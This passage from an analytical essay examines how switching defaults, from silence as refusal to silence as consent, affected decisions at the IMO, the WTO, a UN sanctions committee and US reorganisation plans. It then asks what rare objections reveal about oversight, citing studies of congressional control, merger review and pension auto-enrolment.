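Comparing British instruments can't isolate the effect of the default, because the ones that need approval tend to be more important. Bodies that kept the same business but changed what silence meant provide a better test. The UN's shipping agency did this for safety rules in 1974, the world trade system for its rulings in 1995, and a UN sanctions committee for removals from its list in 2011. All three made it easier for a proposal to pass without everyone's agreement. The US Congress moved the other way in 1984, when it began to require its own approval for presidents' plans to reorganise the government. Other things changed at the same time in all four cases, so they don't fully isolate the effect of the default either.

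### Ship safety rules before and after 1974

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention, which sets minimum standards for building and equipping merchant ships. Under the 1960 version, an amendment could not enter into force until two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. The IMO adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, and none entered into force.

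Few governments had set out to stop the amendments. Governments had already adopted them at the IMO. Each government then had to get the text through its own ministries or parliament before accepting it, and one that never acted counted the same as one that refused.

The 1974 convention introduced what the IMO calls tacit acceptance. An amendment to the technical rules now enters into force on a set date unless more than a third of the governments, or governments whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object first. A government that objects in time can stay outside the amendment even if the amendment binds the others. The convention itself still needed explicit ratification and did not enter into force until May 1980. Amendments have moved faster since then. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted a security code for ships and ports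 in December 2002, and it applied less than 19 months later.

Under both versions, slightly more than a third of the governments could stop an amendment, but after 1974 they had to object, whereas before they could simply not reply. That makes SOLAS the closest of the four cases to a test of the default alone, although the new version also added a tonnage test. The states kept the old rule for the convention's own articles, so they accepted silence as consent only for technical updates.

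### The dispute over net-zero shipping rules

In 2025 the United States tried to switch the default back for one proposal, the IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework. The framework would make large ships use progressively cleaner fuel and charge those that fell short, with the money going into a fund. It was an amendment to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, whose regulations also change by tacit acceptance. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April with the support of 63 states and planned to adopt it in October.

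Bloomberg (2025) reported that the United States proposed "explicit acceptance" instead, which would require nations to opt in after the vote. Saudi Arabia and other opponents backed the change, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Defenders of tacit acceptance replied that the IMO had used it for more than 50 years.

*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that under tacit acceptance the framework could have entered into force 16 months after its adoption. The draft contained fixed dates that depended on that timing, including a first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance, the framework would probably have entered into force much later than autumn 2027, if at all, and BIMCO could not rule out that some requirements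 would by then have become retroactive.

The opponents had a reasonable argument about scope. States had agreed to tacit acceptance for a convention that mostly regulates equipment and discharges, and the framework would have collected very large sums of money. During the drafting, several governments had doubted that MARPOL could include an economic measure, though the IMO's legal division advised that it could if the parties agreed. But the American proposal would also have let governments with no objection to the framework defeat it by failing to act, as earlier governments had defeated the SOLAS amendments.

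The committee never voted on which procedure to use, though BIMCO says it came close before Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. On 17 October, members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the meeting for a year, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. The United States had threatened supporters with tariffs, port levies and visa restrictions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that many countries that had not declared a position voted for the delay, which let them avoid a recorded vote on the framework itself.

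Adopting a MARPOL amendment requires a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. If the 106 countries that voted for or against the adjournment had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes and received 49. Some countries that voted for delay may have favoured the framework, so the gap was probably smaller. Even so, its supporters seem to have had trouble at the adoption stage, which required affirmative votes, before any government's silence could count in their favour.

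Liberia opposed the framework in 2025, and cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) cites an observer who counted Panama among the opponents in 2026. Liberia and Panama run two of the world's largest ship registers. Governments with half the world's tonnage can defeat a regulation by objecting, so a small number of states with large registers could have stopped the framework even after two-thirds had adopted it.

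In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the draft survived the committee's spring session unchanged and that more negotiations were scheduled for the autumn. A week of talks in late November failed to settle the differences. The committee had reserved 4 December to resume the adjourned session, but it extended its ordinary meeting into that day instead and dropped the vote, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

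The meeting ended without new rules, and talks are due to continue in April and October 2027. The European Commission said states had agreed on measures to cut emissions, but avoided the name Net-Zero Framework. The American government said it had prevented a global levy.

Tacit acceptance is still the normal rule. BIMCO says, "Not taking a decision does not set a precedent," and it wants any revised framework to use tacit acceptance too. But the dispute held up three ordinary amendments that the IMO had bundled with the framework, including one on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected a member state to ask for them to be adopted separately.

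### Trade rulings the loser could stop

Before 1995, governments took trade disputes to panels of experts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that set the rules of world trade from 1948. A panel's ruling had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government, itself a member, could block it by objecting. Many losing governments let rulings through anyway, probably because they expected to win cases of their own and wanted the losers to accept those rulings.

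The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this system in 1995 and reversed the rule. Its members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days of receiving it unless a party appeals or all the members agree to reject it. Rejection therefore requires the winning party's agreement, and the members have never rejected a report this way.

One dispute went through both systems. In 1993 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against European import rules that favoured bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The European Community blocked both reports. Once the WTO existed, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States brought a new complaint. The Community lost both the case and its appeal, and could not prevent the members from adopting the ruling in September 1997.

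The Europeans did not comply for years, however. The United States imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999 with the WTO's permission, and the Europeans and the Latin American producers settled only in December 2009. The new default made the ruling certain, but the losing side could still refuse to change its rules and bear the tariffs.

The WTO's record is hard to compare with the GATT's because the two differed in other ways. The WTO covers services and intellectual property as well as goods, has more members, and set deadlines for each stage of a dispute. It also gave governments a right of appeal as a safeguard against bad rulings, because they could no longer block them. A rise in disputes or rulings after 1995 would therefore be weak evidence of the default's own effect.

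That right of appeal later let losing parties block rulings again. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, and three of them had to hear each case. Appointments required a consensus of WTO members, and the United States, which complained that the body was exceeding its powers, blocked new ones under several presidents. The number of serving members fell below three in December 2019, and the last one left in November 2020.

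WTO rules do not let the members adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, leaving the ruling unadopted. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. The United States did it within days of the breakdown, in a dispute with India over steel duties, and Indonesia did it in December 2022 after the EU won a case against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

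The effect is much the same as under the GATT, with two differences. The losing government has to file an appeal, so its refusal is a formal public act. Some governments have also given up the option in advance. In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed to have arbitrators hear appeals between them while the Appellate Body cannot work. The United States has not joined them.

### Removing a name from a sanctions list

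A committee of the 15 UN Security Council members keeps a list of people and organisations linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. All UN members must freeze the assets of those listed and bar the individuals from travelling. The committee decided by consensus, so any one government on it could keep a name on the list against the wishes of the rest.

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from this list. The office has received requests since 17 December 2009 (UN Security Council, 2024). At first the Ombudsperson could only present the facts and arguments, and the committee still needed consensus to act. The Council changed this in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless all 15 governments want to keep it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council. If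 the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays, according to the UN Security Council.

The Ombudsperson, an independent official with no stake in the outcome, therefore decides in each case whether silence counts as approval or refusal. None of the other procedures lets an independent official set the default. A NATO chair or a president chooses what to propose and benefits if nobody objects.

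By September 2024 the office had completed 108 cases since it began, fewer than eight a year. The committee had decided 102 of them, with 71 ending in removal and 31 in refusal (UN Security Council, 2024). An applicant therefore has about a 70 percent chance of success. These figures include cases decided before June 2011, and they do not separate removals that every government supported from those that one government would have blocked under the old rule. Only the second kind would measure the effect of the new rule.

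European courts were pressing for removals at the same time. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because he had no effective way to contest the measures against him. European governments might have stopped enforcing the Security Council's sanctions, so its members had a reason to remove people with weak cases against them, whatever the procedure. The UN took Kadi off its list in October 2012 after he applied to the Ombudsperson.

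Governments that oppose a removal can still refer it to the Security Council, where the ordinary voting rules apply, including the vetoes of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A referral takes the disagreement out of a private committee, and a government then has to defend its position at greater political risk.

### Plans to reorganise the American government

Congress changed its rules for reorganisation plans so often that the plans can be used to compare several objection windows with one another and with affirmative consent. From 1932 it periodically let presidents merge, move or abolish federal offices by submitting a plan, which took effect after a waiting period unless Congress rejected it. Presidents used these powers to set up the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and to make many smaller changes.

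The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2012) lists the plans by president. The table below adds them up and gives the rules that applied in each period. It leaves out the orders Franklin Roosevelt issued under a 1933 law, because Congress had given itself no special way to reject them.

| Plans submitted under laws of | What it took to reject a plan | Submitted | Rejected | Share rejected |
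|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | A vote of either house | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 1939 and 1945 | Votes of both houses | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 1949 to 1955 | A majority of all members of either house | 55 | 13 | 24% |
| 1957 to 1980 | A majority of those voting in either house | 48 | 6 | 13% |
| 1984 | Nothing, since a plan needed approval by both houses and the President | 0 | 0 | None |

Congress rejected 33 of the 126 plans, about one in four. No other objection window described so far comes near that rate over such a long period. One house could reject a plan on its own, the President could not veto its decision, and fast-track rules protected the resolution from delay for most of the period. Congress also received only a few plans a year, each affecting an agency that some members knew well.

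The 11 plans of 1932 inflate the number of rejections. Herbert Hoover submitted them in December, after losing the election, and the House rejected all of them on one day in January 1933. Its committee did not want to bind the next president, and Hoover's budget director had testified that the timing was unwise. Excluding Hoover's plans, Congress rejected 22 of 115, or 19 percent.

Members objected when a plan threatened something they controlled. Three of the plans that Congress rejected under Harry Truman would have turned political appointments, such as those of local postmasters and US marshals, into civil service posts or removed them from the Senate's control. Senators had some influence over who got these jobs.

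Surprisingly, the rejection rate fell after 1957, when Congress made objecting easier by counting only the members who voted. This suggests that dropping a requirement for a majority of all members, like the European Parliament's, may not produce many more objections. But the plans also changed, because from 1964 they could not create a new department and from 1971 each had to keep to one subject. Of the 35 plans submitted after Kennedy's presidency, Congress rejected only one, which concerned the chair of the Tariff Commission.

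This is partly because presidents anticipated objections. All ten of Jimmy Carter's plans took effect, but the 1977 law let him amend a plan within 30 days of sending it to Congress, and he amended six. In 1979 he announced a proposal for a Department of Natural Resources but dropped it when Congress seemed likely to oppose it, so it was never counted as a rejected plan.

Some members of Congress had wanted to reverse the default long before 1984. Senator Robert Byrd introduced a bill in 1973 under which a plan would need a vote of approval, to guard against "default approval by a busy or an apathetic Congress". Four years later Jack Brooks, who chaired the House committee responsible, asked for the same thing. Congress kept the old default but required someone to introduce a resolution of disapproval in each house whenever a plan arrived, so that members had something to vote on even if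 nobody took the initiative to object.

In 1981 the Senate passed a bill that replaced the resolution of disapproval with one of approval. The change sounds like affirmative consent, but it would have left the default in place, because a plan would still have taken effect if neither house voted, or if one approved it and the other did nothing. The House never acted on the bill.

### What the 1984 change did

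The Supreme Court then ruled out the old method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House of Representatives had overturned a decision by the immigration authorities to let Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student, stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote of one house. Both houses must pass a measure and present it to the President. Congress could have kept approval by silence and required a law for every objection, as it later did in the Congressional Review Act. For reorganisation plans it instead required a law for approval, with a fast-track procedure. It also passed a law confirming all the earlier plans, in case the ruling cast doubt on them.

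No president ever submitted a plan under the new rule, but there was little opportunity to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), Ronald Reagan signed the law on 8 November 1984, and it allowed plans to be submitted only while Congress was in session and before the end of December. The Senate had adjourned on 12 October and did not return until 3 January.

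Congress has not renewed the power since. Reagan asked for it again in 1985 and 1986. In 2004 the House passed a version for the intelligence agencies, but it was removed in negotiations with the Senate. Barack Obama asked for it in 2012 to merge six trade and business agencies, but neither house voted on it. A Senate committee supported a bill in 2018, and a House committee supported another in March 2025, which had not passed by that December.

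The practice ended before plans required Congress's approval. Carter submitted the last plan in 1980, and the power to submit plans expired in April 1981, two years before *Chadha*. Under the old rule, each plan took effect unless Congress objected, but the power itself expired unless Congress renewed it. Renewal had always required affirmative consent, and the practice ended when Congress did not give it. Congress had also let the power lapse under the old rule from 1973 to 1977. In 1959 Senator Russell Long had defended such lapses as a way for Congress to be sure that it had not surrendered its power forever.

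Congress could still reorganise the government through ordinary laws. It created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The senior Republican on the Senate committee that considered Obama's request in 2012 cited Homeland Security and the reform of the intelligence agencies as evidence that Congress did not need the President's help. An official replied that Congress had created Homeland Security in response to a crisis, so the example was weak evidence about ordinary changes. He was probably right about smaller changes, because many of the old plans moved a single function between two offices, and a busy Congress rarely makes time for that.

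### Output, speed and the power to refuse

The four changes compare as follows.

| | Ship safety rules | Trade rulings | Sanctions removals | US reorganisation plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of governments | Any member, including the loser, could stop a ruling | Any committee member could keep a name on the list | A plan took effect unless Congress rejected it |
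| New rule | It enters into force unless a third of governments, or half the tonnage, object | A ruling stands unless all members reject it | If the Ombudsperson advises removal, all 15 members must agree to prevent it, or the Council must take the case | A plan needed approval by both houses and the President |
| Before | Six years' amendments, none in force | The European Community blocked both banana rulings | No Ombudsperson until December 2009 | 126 plans, 33 rejected |
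| After | Amendments regularly enter into force on a fixed date | No ruling rejected, but appeals have suspended some since December 2019 | 71 of 102 requests granted, including a few from before the change | No plans |
| What else changed | Tonnage test | Right of appeal, deadlines, wider subjects | Independent review, pressure from European courts | The power had already expired |

Reversing the default increased output most clearly in ship safety, where the old rule had counted inattention as refusal. Under the GATT, by contrast, the European Community deliberately objected to the banana rulings, and it could have done the same under any silence procedure that lets a single member block, as NATO's does. The WTO solved this by raising the number of objections needed to block a ruling beyond what the losing party could gather. The sanctions committee did the same for removals. Reversing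 the default alone will produce more decisions when members are inattentive, but it won't stop a determined opponent from blocking a decision.

The gain in speed is mostly greater certainty about dates. A shipyard can plan for a rule that will apply 16 months after its adoption, which is why BIMCO cares about tacit acceptance even for a framework it expects to change. But the countdown starts only once someone has adopted or recommended something. The net-zero rules have spent more than a year and a half between approval and adoption, and the banana dispute lasted another 12 years after the members adopted the ruling.

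The refusals also moved to whichever stage still needed agreement. At the IMO, opponents contested the adoption of the net-zero rules. At the WTO, the United States withheld its consent to new appeal judges, and the US Congress declined to renew the President's power. Refusing at these earlier stages can do more damage than the veto it replaced. The European Community stopped only one decision when it blocked a banana ruling under the GATT, while the United States left every WTO member without an appeal court when it blocked the appointments.

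## Why objections are rare and what that shows

Congress has disapproved about one agency rule in 2,600, and the European Parliament has blocked about one delegated act in a hundred. Rates this low could mean that an objection window works very well or that everybody ignores it.

Suppose the caterer's client has signed a yearly contract under which each lunch goes ahead unless she objects to the menu by Friday, and she objects to one menu in a hundred. She may simply like the food. The caterer may remember what she has sent back and leave it off the menu before she sees it. Objecting may be more trouble than eating a bad lunch, especially if the contract requires three colleagues to agree with her. Or she may have stopped opening the caterer's emails.

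Objections in public procedures may be rare for the same four reasons: most proposals are acceptable, proposers anticipate objections, objecting is too difficult or needs too many people, or nobody has looked. Several can be true at once, but it matters which one dominates. A client who likes the food, or whose caterer has learned her tastes, gets lunches she would have approved, while one who can't face objecting or doesn't read the menus pays for lunches she would have refused.

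### Two windows with the same objection rate

Call a proposal bad if the person or body entitled to object would want to stop it after reading and understanding it. To stop one, an objector has to notice it, judge it rightly, and be both willing and able to object. If nobody objects to good proposals by mistake, then:

objection rate = share of bad proposals × chance of noticing × chance of judging rightly × chance of being willing and able to object

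Each chance applies only to the bad proposals that passed the previous step, so the chance of judging correctly covers only those that someone noticed. The product of the last three terms is the share of bad proposals that objectors catch.

Two windows can have the same objection rate of about 1 percent but very different results. The table shows what happens to 10,000 proposals in each.

| | Few bad proposals, careful review | Many bad proposals, weak review |
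|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 110 (1.1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Share caught | 90% | 10% |
| Objections | 99 | 100 |
| Bad proposals that take effect | 11 (0.1%) | 900 (9%) |

With weak review, about 80 times as many bad proposals take effect, and the count of objections gives no hint of it.

Catching 90 percent of bad proposals is demanding, because objectors must succeed about 97 percent of the time at each of the three steps. Catching only 10 percent is easy and can happen in different ways. Objectors might notice half of the bad proposals, judge 80 percent of those correctly, and be willing and able to object to a quarter of the ones they judge correctly. Or they might notice only one in ten and object every time. A lower blocking threshold could as much as quadruple the number of objections in the first case but would change nothing in the second.

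Proposers who anticipate objections can respond by making fewer bad proposals. If objectors catch 90 percent of bad proposals, and proposers cut the share of bad proposals from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, the objection rate drops from 9 percent to about 1 percent. A falling objection rate can therefore mean that the objection window is deterring bad proposals.

The formula treats all bad proposals alike. Objectors probably catch the worst ones more often, so many of the 900 might be minor. Some of the 900 also resemble Greece's silence over Kosovo, where the government understood the text, disliked it and let it pass, so they are not missed objections.

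### Control without objections

The case for anticipation comes largely from studies of how Congress supervises federal agencies. Congress rarely held hearings on the agencies and often knew little about their work, and many observers concluded that the agencies were out of control. In 1982 Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that rare hearings are equally consistent with effective control. A committee can reward a cooperative agency with money and friendly appointments and keep hearings as a "club behind the door". The more effective that threat is, the less often the committee has to hold hearings.

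Since the number of hearings could not settle the question, they tested whether an agency's decisions followed the views of the senators who supervised it. They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law and had a reputation as a runaway agency. They measured senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer credit law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses, when the supervising subcommittee was more liberal.

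After the 1976 election, almost all of the subcommittee's members were replaced. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC was still pursuing many cases that the earlier members had favoured, and in 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings and Congress began to curb the agency's powers. On this account, Congress resorted to sanctions because the agency had not yet adjusted to its new supervisors.

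The correlation is weaker evidence than Weingast and Moran suggest. The senators and the FTC may both have been responding to the consumer movement of the time, and Weingast and Moran concede that evidence from one agency does not settle the question. They also point out that a committee may be quite unrepresentative of Congress, so an agency that anticipates its committee's wishes may still be ignoring most of the legislature.

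Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989), in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, developed the idea of latent control, which legislators have when officials adjust their decisions to what they expect legislators to want. They considered it in principle as important as active control. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) applies the argument to the EU. The Commission's democratic legitimacy is weak, so it dislikes public fights with the Parliament and will tend to give way beforehand. Members of the Parliament find it much easier to ask the Commission for a change than to assemble a majority against an act. Kaeding adds that the Commission sends acts to the Parliament all the time and doesn't want the Parliament to get into the habit of blocking them.

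He gives two examples. The Parliament's environment committee drafted an objection about animal testing, and its transport committee drafted one about seat belts for children in aircraft. Both committees withdrew their drafts before voting because the Commission indicated that it would make the changes in a later revision. Neither case appears in a count of blocked measures. But both come from a 2009 article, so they predate delegated acts, and two cases are not much evidence of how often this happens.

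Kaeding and Stack acknowledge that such bargaining often takes place in private and off the record. Influence that leaves no trace produces the same record as neglect, which is the main difficulty with latent control. The theory also fits any record, since frequent objections can mean that anticipation failed and rare ones that it succeeded. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a similar impasse over delegation in general. Some scholars assume that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating power means abdicating it. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this.

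### Bargaining in five American programmes

Bruff and Gellhorn's *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation* (1977) examined the bargaining more directly, through interviews with officials and congressional staff. It covered five federal programmes whose rules Congress could veto without the President's approval, a practice the Supreme Court later ended. In all five, agencies and committees negotiated over the rules and always reached some compromise.

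The energy agency drafted one rule to satisfy small oil refiners, who had influence in Congress. Women's organisations used the committees to keep a requirement they favoured in the rules against sex discrimination in education. The new Federal Election Commission wanted candidates to file their spending reports with it first. House members preferred to file with Congress, so the House vetoed the rule, and the Commission gave way.

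The Election Commission later held hearings around the country, adopted some changes that congressional staff had asked for, and submitted a full set of rules in 1976. The rules had to lie before Congress for 30 working days. Congress refused a request to stay two more days and adjourned on the 28th day, so the rules could not take effect before that year's elections. Inaction by Congress would normally have let the rules take effect, but the days counted only while it was in session.

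These cases are good evidence that proposers anticipate objections when legislators are paying attention. All five programmes were contentious, though, so the cases are weaker evidence about routine rules. Even for these programmes, Congress had at most a few months to review rules that could take years to write. Its staff did much of the work and sometimes had no time for rules that might have proved controversial.

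Anticipating objections also didn't necessarily improve the rules. The refiners and the women's organisations had a second chance to influence them out of public view, while people without contacts in Congress did not. A proposer who wants to avoid an objection has to please those who can cause one, who may not be the people the rule affects.

### Oversight by complaint

Objecting in the European Parliament takes a lot of effort. A member has to master a technical text with little staff support, win over a committee, get the matter onto the agenda and assemble a majority of all members before the deadline. The Council needs less coordination, but Kaeding argues that each government looks mainly for harm to its own country. The Commission can avoid the Council's attention by not hurting any one government badly.

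Legislators also gain little from looking for problems. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that members of Congress get few votes for the time they spend on routine supervision. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls this routine work "police patrols" and distinguishes it from "fire alarms," where legislators wait for people upset by an agency to complain before stepping in.

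Legislators can reasonably examine only some acts when interested groups complain about the others. The Parliament's economic committee publicly discusses one or two delegated acts about once a month, or 12 to 24 a year. Its field accounts for 31 percent of delegated acts, which would have been about 43 in 2016, so it probably discussed between a quarter and just over half of them. But interested groups tell members which acts worry them, so the committee is more likely to pick the right ones. The soybean objection of 2026 also followed lobbying by Argentine exporters.

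Hall and Miler (2008) point out that controls that rely on complaints work only if legislators occasionally intervene. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) explain that legislators might do so because answering a complaint makes a committee and its chair look good to interest groups and constituents. They also reject the view that committees only wait for complaints, and say that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies.

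The harder requirement is that the affected people hear of the proposal before the deadline, understand what it will do to them, and reach a legislator who can still gather enough votes. An industry association employs people to do this, but a consumer who stands to lose £5 a year doesn't and probably wouldn't find it worthwhile. Oversight by complaint should therefore catch most proposals that hurt an organised group badly, and miss many that hurt a large number of people slightly.

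So a lack of complaints is fairly good evidence that an industry can accept a rule, but poor evidence that its customers can. It is weakest as evidence where the public learns of a text only after its adoption, as is usual at NATO, because only the members' own missions can spot problems beforehand.

### Telling deterrence from neglect

The four explanations lead to different expectations about things other than the number of objections.

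| Observation | Proposals are acceptable | Proposers anticipate objections | Objecting is too costly | Nobody looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to drafts before the window opens | Few | Many, matching objectors' complaints | Few | Few |
| Later regret among those who stayed silent | Rare | Rare | Common, and they disliked the proposal at the time | Common, and the proposal surprises them |
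| Careful re-reading of a random sample | Finds few bad proposals | Finds few | Finds many that objectors knew about | Finds many that objectors had missed |
| Deliberately faulty test items | Could go either way | Reviewers catch most | Reviewers catch most | Reviewers miss most |
| A lower blocking threshold | Little change | Drafts change more than the objection rate | More objections | Little change |
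| Abolishing the window | Little change | Proposals get worse | Little change | Little change |

The most direct way to test whether an objection window deters mergers is to abolish it, and the United States did this for some company mergers in 2001. Firms planning a merger above a certain size must notify the federal competition authorities and wait before completing it, so that the authorities can object. Congress raised the threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes nearly all of the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny.

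A count of blocked mergers before 2001 would have missed most of this effect. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) adds that few mergers are blocked because firms usually restructure a deal that the authorities challenge. It is less clear how much harm the extra mergers did. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) stresses that Wollmann's data could not show that these mergers reduced competition. Evidence from one industry suggests that some did. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers between American dialysis providers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, whereas the authorities policed the reported ones effectively.

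Firms also avoid objection windows. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes firms arranging deals so that the authorities never review them, which resembles a minister choosing a memorandum of understanding over a treaty. This also keeps the objection rate low, without benefiting the people entitled to object.

Missouri's legislature lost its window to object to agency rules in January 1997, when the state's Supreme Court struck down its veto power. Stiglitz (2014), in *Unitary Innovations and Political Accountability*, compared Missouri's laws from 1990 to 2004 with those of six neighbouring states, more than 30,000 laws in all. Missouri's drafting had roughly followed its neighbours' until the ruling. Afterwards, its laws gave agencies less room, using about 0.7 fewer permissive words such as "reasonable" and "may" per 1,000 words, compared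 with a norm of about seven. Legislators also added about eight more bans on spending money for particular purposes for every hundred laws that dealt with appropriations.

Missouri's legislators would have had little reason to replace a veto they thought worthless. They may also have been retaliating against the court, as Stiglitz suggests. He measured what legislators did, so we can't tell whether agencies had been softening their rules to avoid the veto.

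The strongest evidence on how the blocking threshold affects objections comes from the Congressional Review Act. Disapprovals cluster after a change of president, when objectors no longer need two-thirds majorities to override a veto, so many earlier rules probably survived because objectors lacked the votes. But a lower threshold doesn't always produce more objections, as the reorganisation plans after 1957 show.

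Individual changes to drafts are easy to find, as with Jimmy Carter's amended reorganisation plans. Only a systematic comparison would show how common such changes are and whether they answer the objectors' complaints. This looks feasible for delegated acts, because the Commission circulates drafts before it adopts them. Outsiders could not make the comparison for NATO while its drafts and letters of objection stay private.

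Repeal by a different majority is a misleading sign of regret. Congress's recent votes against old land-use plans show what Republicans wanted in 2025, but little about whether earlier members had overlooked anything. The Commons debates held after the 40-day period for annulling an instrument are a clearer sign, because somebody had noticed in time but could not get a debate before the period ended.

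An official could test whether reviewers notice problems and judge them correctly by putting a wrong figure into some of the drafts that a committee's staff check, then correcting it before the deadline. The test would need a fair number of planted errors, because even a staff that caught all 20 might still be missing up to about 14 percent of such errors. It also couldn't measure willingness to object, since reporting a planted error doesn't isolate a government from its allies as a real objection can.

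Two existing bodies do something close to re-reading. The UK's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments reported faults in about one in ten of the instruments it examined in the 2024–26 session, but it looked only for legal or drafting faults, most of which would not justify rejecting the whole instrument. About 70 percent of the cases decided by the UN sanctions Ombudsperson ended in removal from the list, but the only applicants were people who thought they had a case, and a listing may have been right when the committee made it and wrong ten years later.

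A random sample would avoid the problem of who applies, and it need not be large. Suppose careful reviewers re-read 50 proposals that took effect. If the original review was weak, as in the earlier table, about one in 11 is bad, and the chance of finding none among the 50 is under 1 percent. If the original review was careful, only about one in 900 is bad, and the chance of finding any is about 5 percent. The European Parliament received 901 delegated acts in its 2019–2024 term, so its committees could test their own review by re-reading about one act in 18.

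## How individuals respond to defaults and to time-limited vetoes over machines

NATO governments have diplomats at headquarters who read drafts, and members of the European Parliament have committees and lobbyists to warn them about bad ones. An individual such as the caterer's client has to read the proposed menu herself. Employers and courts sometimes send the same proposal to thousands of people in her position, which makes it possible to count how many reply.

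### Joining a pension by doing nothing

On 1 April 1998 a large American health and insurance company changed how employees joined its 401(k), a workplace pension they pay into from their salary. Until then, anyone who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the administrator, choose how much to pay in, and pick investments. After that date the company enrolled every new employee who did not decline. It put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk fund, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

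In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for between 3 and 15 months. Among the earlier hires, 37 percent had joined the pension, compared with 86 percent of the later ones. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, but Madrian and Shea found that letting people in sooner had by itself made almost no difference to membership.

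About one new hire in seven therefore stayed out, a decision each could make alone. Congress objects to agency rules, and the European Parliament to delegated acts, far less often.

Most of those who stayed in also accepted the company's terms. Of the automatically enrolled members, 76 percent were contributing the default 3 percent, though they could have changed their rate in any month. Only 11 percent of the earlier members had picked that rate after the same length of service, and 30 percent had picked 6 percent. Madrian and Shea also cite two other employers where 65 and 80 percent of members were still at the default rate one and two years after automatic enrolment began.

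Some of these people would have joined anyway and paid in more. If the default had affected only those who would otherwise have stayed out, about 53 percent of later hires would have been paying 3 percent, but 65 percent were. So roughly 12 in every 100 new hires, about a third of the 37 who would have signed up by themselves, would probably have chosen some other rate. They were able to fill in the form but still ended up on terms they would not have chosen.

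The average contribution among members fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay, but if we count non-members as saving nothing, the average per employee rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent. The long-run gain is less certain, because many of the earlier hires would have joined after a few more years in the job. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) cites Madrian and Shea's own simulations, which suggested that total savings could be lower after only a few years than under a plan that makes people decide. In a 2024 study of nine company pensions, James Choi and colleagues estimated the lasting gain from automatic enrolment at only about 0.6 percent of income, partly because people change jobs and take their money out.

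Having to sign up had kept out low-paid and younger employees most. Membership ranged from 13 to 68 percent depending on pay among the earlier hires, and from 80 to 95 percent among the later hires, whom the company enrolled automatically. The gap between white and black employees shrank from 21 percentage points to 7. If low-paid employees had stayed out because they didn't want a pension, more of them should have declined once the company enrolled them. Neither overall membership rate measures how many employees wanted a pension, because the 37 percent for earlier hires leaves out people who never got round to joining and the 86 percent for later hires includes people who never got round to leaving.

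### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In each, one group had to act to get an option and another had to act to avoid it. Where the outcome was yes or no, people took the option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. Across all the results, the difference was 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

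The effect varied widely around that average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 cases, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2 percent of this variation. Defaults worked better than average in consumer decisions and worse in environmental ones.

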